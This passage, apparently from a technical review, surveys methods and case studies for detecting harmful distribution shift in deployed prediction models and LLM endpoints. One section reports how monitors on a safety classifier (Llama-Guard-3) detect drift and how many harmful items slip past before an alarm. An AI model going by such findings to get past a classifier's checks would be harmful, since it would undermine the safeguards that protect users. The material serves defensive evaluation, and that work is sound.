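*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the martingales so that a mild covariate shift no longer sets them off. In the paper's example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. An influx of young adults is harmless because the model has seen many of them and their risk is easy to predict. An influx of patients much older than those it was trained on is harmful, and so is a new microbe that causes especially severe infections in children.

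The adaptation reweights past cases. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases, 90 of them young patients with small prediction errors and 9 elderly patients with large ones. A new elderly patient has a larger prediction error than all but four of the past cases, all four of them elderly. Counting the new patient, 5 of 100 errors are at least this large, so the p-value is 0.05, and a run of such patients would build up evidence of a shift. If elderly patients are now five times as common relative to young ones, each elderly case, including the new one, counts five times, and the p-value becomes 25/140, or about 0.18. When the weights are right and the relation between age and sepsis is unchanged, the p-values are again spread evenly and the evidence doesn't grow.

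A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the software starts adapting the weights. If the main alarm still fires, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. If the main alarm fires but the input monitor detects no shift, they diagnose a concept shift. In simulations of the three sepsis scenarios, averaged over 20 runs, the method raised no alarm for the young adults and gave the right diagnosis for the other two. The diagnosis is less clear when both kinds of shift happen together. If the hospital received older patients and a new microbe in the same month, both monitors could fire, and staff might attribute the alarms to the patients' ages alone.

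The method needs labels, because the software can't compute a prediction error without the outcome. It also depends on good estimates of how much more common each kind of input has become. If the estimates are wrong, a harmless shift can set off the alarm, or the reweighting can hide part of a harmful one. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication to add an assumption missing from earlier versions. They call it bag sufficiency, and it concerns the collection of records without their order. They state that the correction does not affect the experiments.

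Prinster and colleagues call the shifts that set off their alarm harmful, but the alarm is not set to a tolerated level of error. It fires when prediction errors differ from those expected from the reweighted past data. The betting scheme covers p-values that are too high as well as too low, so unexpectedly small errors can also build up evidence for an alarm. Prinster and colleagues argue that methods that track average loss tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly, which may well be true. Their own method also starts with labelled reference cases, which should lessen the problem with shifts present from the first record. But an operator who has promised to keep the error rate below a stated limit still needs the comparison that Podkopaev and Ramdas make.

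### Fewer labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, keep the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas but replace the live labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error on each input. The second model can estimate the size of errors poorly as long as it ranks most of the large ones above the small ones, which may be easy if the first model fails mainly on a few recognisable groups.

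The researchers use labelled reference data to choose two cut-offs. The first defines a high error, and the second is the estimated error above which the software flags a record. They look for a pair that flags as many high errors as possible while keeping the proportion of flagged records with low error below a limit, such as 20 per cent. In live use, the software tracks the share of records it flags.

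This supports a conclusion about real errors only under one assumption. Over the live period, records that the software flags but that have low error must be no more common than they were in the reference data. Then

$$P_{\text{live}}(\text{high error})\ \ge\ P_{\text{live}}(\text{flagged})-P_{\text{ref}}(\text{flagged, low error})$$

Suppose 10 per cent of reference records have high errors. If the software catches 70 per cent of these and a fifth of its flags are wrong, it flags 8.75 per cent of all records, including 1.75 per cent flagged wrongly. If the flagged share later doubles to 17.5 per cent, at least 15.75 per cent of live records have high errors, provided wrong flags still make up no more than 1.75 per cent of records. If the additional flags instead come from unusual but easy inputs, the alarm is unjustified.

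With this bound, the alarm can also miss real damage. If the tolerance is two percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the bound exceeds 12 per cent. If the software still catches 70 per cent of high errors and its wrong flags stay at the reference level, the share of high errors has to rise from 10 to above 17 per cent before the alarm sounds. If the software catches only 40 per cent, the share has to exceed 30 per cent. The alarm can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because such a shift doesn't affect the flagged share.

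Amoukou and colleagues tested the flags on four public data sets about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most records of one kind from the training data, so that the first model would perform poorly on them, and then gradually brought those records back. The second models explained less than 30 per cent of the variance in the size of errors, but the flags still caught between 40 and 90 per cent of high errors. In live data, the proportion of wrong flags was almost always below 25 per cent, though it sometimes reached 40 per cent.

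This is good evidence that a weak estimate of error can be useful. But the experiment is close to the best case for the method, because the errors were concentrated in groups that a single feature identifies, and the shift consisted of more records from those groups. Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations of their assumption in realistic settings, and do not claim that it always holds exactly. An operator without live labels can't check whether the violations are still small.

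Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few labels at every step along with many predicted ones. Another model, or even the monitored model itself, supplies a predicted answer for every record. The estimate of the average loss at each step is

$$\hat R=\hat R_{\text{true, labelled}}+\eta\left(\hat R_{\text{predicted, unlabelled}}-\hat R_{\text{predicted, labelled}}\right)$$

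where η sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose that η is 1 and the predicted answers imply an error rate of 6 per cent among 1,500 unlabelled records. Among 100 labelled records they imply 5 per cent, and the true rate is 9. The estimate is 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 per cent. The labelled records show how far off the predictions are, so on average the estimate is correct even when the predictions are bad.

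The limit on false alarms holds however good or bad the predictions are, but only if the labelled records are a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. If reviewers label only the conversations that users complain about, the correction for prediction errors is wrong. With a random sample, bad predictions only delay alarms, because they add noise and can widen the confidence bound.

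In an image experiment with one labelled and 15 unlabelled records per step, noise in the pictures gradually increased, and the average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method fired at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using the labels alone, fired at about step 800. A monitor without labels by Schirmer and colleagues, which relies on an assumption similar to that of Amoukou and colleagues, did not fire. In the second experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and the researchers fed in harder ones from step 200. The loss passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without them. When the strongest of five models supplied the predictions, the alarm came at about step 450.

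The predictions brought a useful but modest gain in the image experiment, shortening the delay between the loss becoming excessive and the alarm from 200 steps to 160, which also saved 40 labels. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, so an operator with a stricter limit would have to wait longer with either method.

How much the predictions help depends on the correlation ρ between the true and predicted losses. With n labelled and N unlabelled records per step and the best choice of η, the variance of the estimate is

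$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the true loss. With 15 unlabelled records for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 76 per cent and a correlation of 0.5 by 23 per cent. The estimate can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for that wider range, so a small cut in variance may not speed up the alarm at all.

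For rare harms, even a good automated reviewer adds little in this scheme. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. When 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, over 90 per cent of its flags are wrong, the correlation between flags and harm is about 0.24, and the variance falls by less than 6 per cent. The operator would do better to have people check every flagged output. Among 37,500 outputs, the reviewer would flag about 40, of which 3 would be harmful at the normal rate. After a rise to 3 in 10,000, it would flag about 46, of which 9 would be harmful. The calculation with 30,000 labels gave the same expected counts of harmful outputs, but here people would check fewer than 50 outputs. This reduction in labelling depends on the reviewer continuing to catch 80 per cent of harmful outputs. If the increase comes from a kind of harm it doesn't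 detect, the expected number of harmful outputs among those flagged stays at 3, and only labels on randomly chosen unflagged outputs can reveal the problem.

### Monitors on a safety classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) compared several monitors on Llama-Guard-3, a widely available safety classifier, without labels on the live traffic. To catch harmful outputs, a safety classifier reads each request to a chatbot together with the reply and decides whether to block it. The number of blocked items would be a poor signal, because harmful material that the classifier wrongly passes doesn't add to the count.

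Their own monitor has small statistical models, trained on labelled examples, that use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. It counts the items with a high estimated probability of error, separately for passed and blocked items, and adds up the evidence as CUSUM does. The second monitor applies a KS test to the classifier's confidence scores. The third, ATC, estimates accuracy from the share of items with low confidence, and the researchers adapted it to run continuously.

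Each monitor's threshold was set by replaying traffic without drift, allowing a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm in each stream of 19,000 items. The streams with drift included material from one of ten harm categories that had been left out when training the monitor. This material's share of the stream rose steadily from zero towards 30 per cent.

| Monitor | Alarms on 90 streams without drift | Alarms on 100 streams with drift | Median share of added material at first alarm |
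|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's monitor | 14 | 100 | 11.5% |
| KS test on confidence scores | 0 | 100 | 13.4% |
| ATC | 90 | not reported | not reported |

With the allowance at 30 per cent, ATC fired every time because the share of low-confidence items was 6.1 per cent in the calibration traffic and 7.3 per cent in the later traffic without drift. Evidence from this small difference accumulated until it crossed the threshold. An ATC alarm at this setting is therefore no evidence of drift, since it would have come anyway. With the allowance cut to 5 per cent, ATC fired on only 8 of the 90 streams, but Sandoval and Topcu give no detection rate for that setting.

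The new monitor gave earlier warnings than the KS test but raised more false alarms. Its false-alarm rate of 15.6 per cent is within the allowance, but if only one stream in 20 contained drift like this, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The KS test did well without any information about which verdicts were wrong. But the 90 streams without drift were repeated draws from one assembled stream, so the KS test might raise false alarms on other traffic even though it raised none here.

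Even with early warning, roughly 45 to 170 harmful items would have passed the classifier before a typical alarm. By then the added material had reached 11.5 per cent of traffic, and about 7,300 items had arrived since the drift began, some 420 of them from the new category. Harmful items that the classifier let through made up 10 to 41 per cent of the added material, depending on the category.

All ten categories made the classifier miss more harmful material. The comparison included no streams with a harmless shift, so it shows only how well the monitors distinguish harmful drift from no drift. A KS test on confidence scores might also raise an alarm when users take up a harmless new topic, and so might the new monitor if its error estimates are poor on that topic. Sandoval and Topcu note that drift can make those estimates unreliable and that they tested only simulated drift on a single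 classifier.

After an alarm, the researchers obtained labels for a sample of the traffic and retrained the small models that estimate errors. They accepted the result if the system caught nearly as much harmful material as before the drift, without blocking much more harmless material. The retrained system met this standard in 79 of 100 trials, typically with 600 labels. In 35 of those 79, the retrained models caught no more harmful material than the old ones on the test sample, though samples of 300 items are too small to show whether the retraining was unnecessary.

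Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which one new category followed another. After each successful repair, they added the new material to the reference data and recalibrated the monitor. In two of the sequences, the last category set off no alarm, although both of these categories had done so in all ten trials against clean traffic. By then, 43 and 54 per cent of the reference data came from earlier attacks, and the new material no longer changed the counts. The researchers collected labels only after an alarm, so they had none to check whether the last category was doing harm.

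## Records and interviews from deployed prediction models

COVID-19 caused a large data shift with a known date, and hospitals had stored data from before and after it. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital system in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. They used an input alarm with a fixed threshold, a p-value of 0.05, but they ran it afterwards on stored images, so no clinician received it.

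### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The monitored model estimates which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, are present in an X-ray. One detector compressed each image to 512 numbers, another used the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three applied a maximum mean discrepancy test, without correcting for repeated checks. For the COVID-19 comparison, each window held 500 images from 30 days or more, with a 30-day gap between the reference and current windows.

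The combined detector fired after the first wave began and again after it ended, each time with a delay. The model's ROC AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. For an operator worried about harm, the result also means that the detector can fire without a measured loss of performance.

The shift could still have been harmful. The ROC AUC covered only the 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19, so missing it would not in itself have lowered the score. Software had also extracted the correct answers, or labels, from the radiologists' written reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort labels produced this way. The alarm also doesn't identify what changed. Patients with other illnesses stayed away from hospital during the first wave, so the mix of patients changed along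 with the appearance of their lungs.

The researchers also created shifts of known size by replacing between 5 and 50 per cent of the images in the current window with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images per window, the combined detector fired when 5 per cent were replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35. It did not fire until 30 per cent were replaced when the new images came from patients over 65 or from inpatients.

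Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, but group size explains part of it. Only 6 per cent of patients were aged 18 to 35, so replacing 5 per cent of the window with patients of that age raises their share by 4.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Patients over 65 already made up 62 per cent, so the same replacement with patients over 65 raises their share by only 1.9 points. Group size can't explain all of the difference, because the detectors found increases in inpatients (57 per cent of patients) more easily than increases in outpatients (19 per cent).

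When the share of men rose, the image detector's p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images per window. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once 40 per cent of the window had been replaced, which would raise the share of men to 70 per cent if half the patients were men to begin with. A simple test on the sex recorded in the patients' files would need about 90 records per window to detect the same change with 80 per cent power. The hospitals produced roughly 4,000 usable images a month, so the image detector needed a month of X-rays to detect a change that the test on the files could have detected in about a day.

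Performance averages also changed little under most of these artificial shifts. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averages changed by less than 3 per cent, while scores for individual findings changed more.

Kore and colleagues recommend input alarms mainly as a prompt to measure performance again. One of their reasons is that the sample used to measure performance may no longer match the current patients, so an alarm can help even operators who already measure it regularly. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and reviewers check 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the patient mix. They will find an error rate of 11 per cent. If nine patients in ten are now women, the true rate is 19 per cent, but the monthly check will still give 11. An alarm on the inputs would warn the reviewers that their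 sample is out of date.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs algorithm to estimate each veteran's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened by the following March. They report no live alarm on the inputs, but in retrospect they marked an input as shifted when its average had changed by at least 0.1 standard deviations, a measure called the standardised mean difference.

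The table covers the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the group that several VA programmes treat as high risk. The third column comes from the study's published counts.

| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Share of outcomes the algorithm caught | Flagged veterans who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
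| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The study's main result is that the positive predictive value (last column) fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. Over the same period, the false-positive rate rose by about a third of a percentage point, which Kolla and colleagues say amounts to 18,288 more false positives.

Most of this decline follows from the falling number of hospital stays and deaths. The VA flags the top tenth of scores whatever the level of risk, so

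$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{\text{share of outcomes caught}\times\text{outcome rate}}{\text{share flagged}}$$

If the algorithm had caught the same share of outcomes in 2020 as in 2016, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the predictive value to about 14.4 per cent. The algorithm was about as good in 2020 as in 2016 at finding the veterans who would go into hospital or die.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. About 2.7 of the 4 percentage points were lost between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores run only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning to disrupt American hospitals. None of the three periods they compare isolates that drop. They also note that better data and new diagnostic criteria can change an outcome rate, and either might have contributed.

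Nineteen inputs passed the 0.1 cut-off between 2016 and 2020, among them office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions, blood pressure and some laboratory results. Most of these shifts occurred between 2019 and 2020, so an alarm with that cut-off would probably have fired for most of these inputs after most of the decline had happened. The alarm would also have been little help in repairing the algorithm, because performance drifted just as much when the researchers retrained it on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected.

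One of the VA's own quality measures did not show the change. The measure, the proportion of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, was 2.9 per cent for 2018 and 2.8 per cent for 2020. Among those who received a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61 to 69 per cent.

### Statistically significant and clinically important declines

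A statistically significant decline can be clinically unimportant if it is too small to change how patients should be treated or whether the tool is worth using. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that drift-detection methods test for statistical significance, while hospitals have little guidance on defining clinical importance.

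With about 550,000 veterans flagged a year, even a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the predictive value would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Staff would hardly notice it, since they would still contact about 5.5 flagged veterans for each one who has the outcome. The actual fall raised that number to 7. The extra contacts may be tolerable if they are telephone calls, but if they are scarce appointments, they leave fewer for other patients.

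Changes in the inputs provide even more extreme examples. The share of women among the veterans rose from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent between 2016 and 2017. That is a difference of about 25 standard errors, but the standardised mean difference is only 0.015, and the algorithm performed no worse.

A fall in performance can also matter even when it isn't statistically significant. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, the share of outcomes the algorithm caught fell from 50.2 to 48.0 per cent, which Kolla and colleagues estimate at 3,534 fewer veterans correctly identified as high risk. Their 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −4.9 to +0.3 points, so the fall isn't significant by the usual rule. But they computed the interval on resamples smaller than the full data, which they acknowledge makes it too wide. On the full counts, chance would explain only about 0.3 points of the fall.

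Davis and colleagues followed two models deployed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center month by month. They describe no fixed-threshold alarm on either model's inputs. One model estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days, and the hospital judges it by the number of flagged patients staff must screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, but the number jumped in February 2021 and the median was 136 from then on.

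The hospital had begun to apply the unchanged model to a much broader group of patients, and within the original group the median was 22. An alarm on predictive value would have fired correctly, but retraining would have been the wrong first response. Davis and colleagues think that screening 136 patients may still be feasible, depending on what it costs and what it prevents.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

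The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the model's warnings after nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the warnings there and at three other health systems.

Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts the model generated each day rose from 953 to 1,363. The proportion of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the proportion would have risen only to 14 per cent, so the rest of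 the increase came from additional alerts.

These alerts concerned individual patients. Wong and colleagues describe no alarm on the distribution of the model's inputs, and the evidence that led to the pause came from nurses. The published counts allow a rough calculation of PSI for the model's output. With two bins, alert and no alert, and the week three weeks before the first case as the reference, PSI is about 0.10 three weeks after the first case and 0.14 five weeks after. Under Lewis's rule, these values would have warranted a closer look, but an alarm set at 0.25 would never have fired, even though the number of alerts per patient had more than doubled for the nurses.

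Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether it had become less accurate. They note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The increase in alerts could therefore have been harmful even if the error rate did not rise.

### Fixed limits at a retailer

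Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that has been running at the American retailer Target for more than six months. Every four hours it samples product recommendations, and OpenAI's o3 language model scores each one from 1 to 10 for relevance. A score of 3 or below creates an item alert. The team has since added two drift checks, which run separately for each type of recommendation and compare the average score and the share of item alerts with fixed limits.

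| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drift | Current run with the past 7 days | Score down 1.5, or alert share up 15 points | Score down 2.5, or alert share up 25 points |
| Gradual drift | Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Score down 1.0, or alert share up 10 points | Score down 2.0, or alert share up 20 points |

These checks apply distance thresholds to the model's output, not its input. Nesen and colleagues call the limits initial heuristics chosen by the operators, and have not yet measured how often the checks raise false alarms or how long they take to detect a real problem.

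Some of the team's published figures allow a rough estimate of how often chance alone would cause a warning. In one typical run, the model scored 247 pairs of products for bundles, items that customers are meant to buy together, and 38.5 per cent of them set off an item alert. Pairs that share a starting product tend to be good or bad together, so the confidence interval in another of the team's experiments implies that 247 pairs carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. The share of pairs setting off an alert would then rise by 15 points by chance in about 1 per cent of runs. At 42 runs a week, that is a false warning roughly every two weeks. For related products, with 1,065 pairs per run, the same 15-point limit would almost never produce a false warning.

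A substantial decline can stay within these limits. The 30-day average includes the latest seven days, so after a sudden and lasting rise in the alert share, the gap between the two averages never exceeds 23/30 of the rise. A lasting rise of 12 points would stay below the limits of both checks, apart from sampling noise, and a month later it would be part of the baseline. If the alert share rises steadily, the gap settles at 11.5 times the daily increase. The alert share can therefore climb by 0.8 points a day, or 24 points in a month, without a warning. Nesen and colleagues intend the checks to complement regular rescoring of a fixed set of examples, which would reveal a change in the language model that does the scoring but not worsening recommendations.

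The evidence on whether alerts were correct concerns the item alerts. Experts reviewed 116 of them and considered 98 (84 per cent) worth acting on, but only 65 (56 per cent) met the stricter definition of a poor recommendation. Item alerts revealed both defects that the team describes. In one, the system had filled empty places in its recommendations for a children's board book with an adult horror novel and other unsuitable titles. In an offline comparison, a new set of algorithms cut the alert share for such bundles from 41.6 to 9.8 per cent.

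The 116 alerts came from an earlier version of the scoring instructions, which Target's team replaced partly because it produced more alerts than the reviewers could handle. On recommendations that people had labelled, the new version flagged 20 per cent of pairs, down from 24 per cent, but it caught 58 per cent of the poor ones, down from 75 per cent.

### What engineers do with alarms

Other organisations make the same trade less deliberately, by ignoring alarms or switching them off. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), based on interviews with 18 engineers, found that their most common complaint about handling data errors was alerts that fired while the model was performing adequately. Engineers took turns on call for 7 or 14 days, and one said the team dreaded those shifts. The same engineer said the system would report that an alert had fired about 1,000 times and been "ignored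 45% of time". Some engineers silenced alerts altogether, at the risk of missing a real decline. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), lists muting alerts among the bad practices found.

The figure of 45 per cent is one person's recollection of one alert. Ignoring the alert may even have been sensible, if the engineers could see that nothing was wrong. Muting an alarm is worse than ignoring it, because the absence of alerts then gives no information about the model.

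*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77 per cent of whom said they monitored their systems in production. Only 34 per cent, about 31 people, answered the open question about difficulties. Of the difficulties they described, 40 per cent concerned the extra work and cost of monitoring, a group that includes fatigue from false alarms, and 31 per cent concerned setup and configuration, including the choice of alert thresholds. The survey does not count alert fatigue separately, so it shows that the problem occurs outside the 18 interviews but not how common it is.

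A problem can take a long time to fix even when the alarm is quick. About 40 per cent of the people who reported how long they take to find and fix a problem said three days or more.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which report trouble with thresholds and the quality of alerts. Nineteen sources offer remedies, such as thresholds that adapt to the data, but the review still lists repeated and false alerts as an open problem. About twice as many sources report difficulty finding which component caused a fault (31 sources) as report trouble with thresholds and alerts, and nearly as many report unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30). An engineer who can't trace an alarm to a cause has little reason to investigate the next one, even if the first one was correct.

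These interviews and surveys are good evidence that too many unhelpful alarms change how people respond. They don't show how many harmful shifts went unnoticed as a result, because none of them compares the alarms people ignored with what later happened to the model.

### Late labels, treatment and the choice of cases

Judging whether an alarm was right requires the correct answers, or labels, for the period it covers. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that labels sometimes never came and otherwise arrived at least two weeks late. Another organisation paid freelancers to label about 20 records a day. At that rate, it would take 110 days to collect the roughly 2,200 labels needed in each window to detect a rise in error from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent. Some labels never exist because the operator acted on the prediction. For example, a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant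 would have repaid it.

In medicine, a useful prediction can look wrong because staff acted on it and prevented the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into hospital without extra care, and the extra care prevents half of those stays. Only 15 patients go into hospital, so the measured predictive value is 15 per cent instead of 30, even though the model was right about all 30. If staff then tire of the warnings and stop responding, the measured value returns to 30 per cent and the model appears to improve. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on such records can remove the signals that made the model useful.

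The second Vanderbilt model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In the last year of the record, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. Care could have improved, or the model could have begun to overestimate risk, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions isn't enough to tell which. The veterans' record is similarly ambiguous, because a veteran who needed treatment but avoided hospital during the pandemic counts as a false positive, even though the algorithm had correctly identified a sick person.

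The published cases are also a poor sample of what alarms usually do. The X-ray, veterans' and sepsis studies all cover the start of the pandemic, a shift that every hospital already knew about. Researchers have less reason to write about a month when an alarm fired because a data field was renamed, or when nothing happened. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

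Estimating how often alarms are right would require a complete log of a system's alarms and labels for a random sample of records from periods with and without an alarm. The veterans' study comes closest for periods without an alarm, because it has outcomes for every year. It found no significant decline in performance and no notable input shifts between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But it does not report a live input alarm, so those two years can't be used to test whether the absence of an alarm was correct.

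## Measurements of change in deployed language models

Most people who use a large language model reach it through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves the model to outside users. They can't inspect the model's weights, and the provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it without telling them. An outsider can look for a change by sending the same prompts in two periods and comparing the replies. Because the prompts are fixed, a change in what users ask can't cause a difference in the replies, whereas in the hospital and retail records the people using the system could change as well as the system.

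Traffic still adds noise to the measurements. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly affects rounding inside the model. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different probabilities from hour to hour, and an outside observer has to distinguish a lasting change from this fluctuation.

### An early comparison of benchmark scores

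Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several benchmarks. According to Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour shifted measurably over several months. But as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the versions were openly different, so the comparison measured the effect of updates and did not detect silent ones.

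A lower benchmark score need not mean lower ability. If a benchmark for identifying primes includes only prime numbers, a model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent. If an update makes it always answer no, its score falls to zero, though neither version can recognise a prime. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would score 50 per cent. Changes in output format can also lower scores. If a grader runs the model's response unedited as code, one added line of explanation makes a correct program fail.

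Balanced questions and a grader that removes such wrapping would fix both problems. A defender of the original scores can argue that a new format is a real change for anyone whose software reads the replies directly, and Leshin and colleagues list broken parsers among the harms of drift. On that view, the score is evidence of a compatibility problem rather than a less capable model.

### Log-probability tracking

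A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the 5 to 20 log-probabilities returned. If a token is missing from one reply, they give it the lowest log-probability in that reply.

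They average each token's log-probability within each period. With T tokens and averages ā, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens have average log probabilities of −1.0, −2.0 and −3.5 in the first period and −1.2, −1.7 and −3.9 in the second, S is 0.3, which means their probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 1.35. To get a p-value, the researchers pool the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often S is at least as large as the observed value.

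The new method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single step of further training to the removal of all the weights. Using ten replies from each version, it had an average ROC AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test with 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, but the new method was much better at detecting small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about a thousandth of the weights were removed, while the algebra test reached that level only when a sixteenth were removed. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

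The researchers then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They used a different alarm rule, which compares the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. The alarm fires when S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, with the mean and standard deviation taken over 100 values. The first condition is a distance threshold, and the second adjusts for each endpoint's usual noise. A significance threshold of 0.05 would have produced about 19,000 false alarms over the 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons, even if nothing had changed.

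The alarm flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers contacted providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes the alarms on its endpoints more plausible but does not confirm any particular one.

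The researchers tested for false alarms only in the laboratory, by comparing each unchanged model with itself 1,000 times under simulated traffic. They give no false-alarm rate for the live endpoints because they had no record of when an endpoint was unchanged, so they rely on the two strict conditions there. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so those two are unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. In another case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts text into tokens. The 37 alarms are therefore good evidence of some change in the service, but weaker evidence of a change in a model.

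The live rule is also less sensitive than the laboratory test. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, and a single step of training probably changes it far less. Because the rule compares adjacent days, it can also miss a large change that the provider makes gradually. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years, which suggests large, sudden changes were rare there but is weak evidence about small or gradual ones.

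### Methods that read only the text

Only 23 per cent of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the returned text. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two possible next tokens are nearly tied.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of token. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap g in the model's internal scores, its probability at temperature τ is

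$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dg}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}$$

At an exact tie, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the sensitivity to a change in the gap g grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of 0.02 in the gap raises the first token's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If the first token already leads by 1, the same shift has no visible effect. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and server fluctuations make near-ties behave like them.

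The researchers find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. They then collect 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and three new replies to each at every check.

Three replies per prompt are too few for the simplest rule, which raises an alarm when a token from the reference fails to reappear. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies to a prompt will be the same a quarter of the time, so 76 per cent of five-prompt checks would raise at least one false alarm. In the experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token shares) over the prompts.

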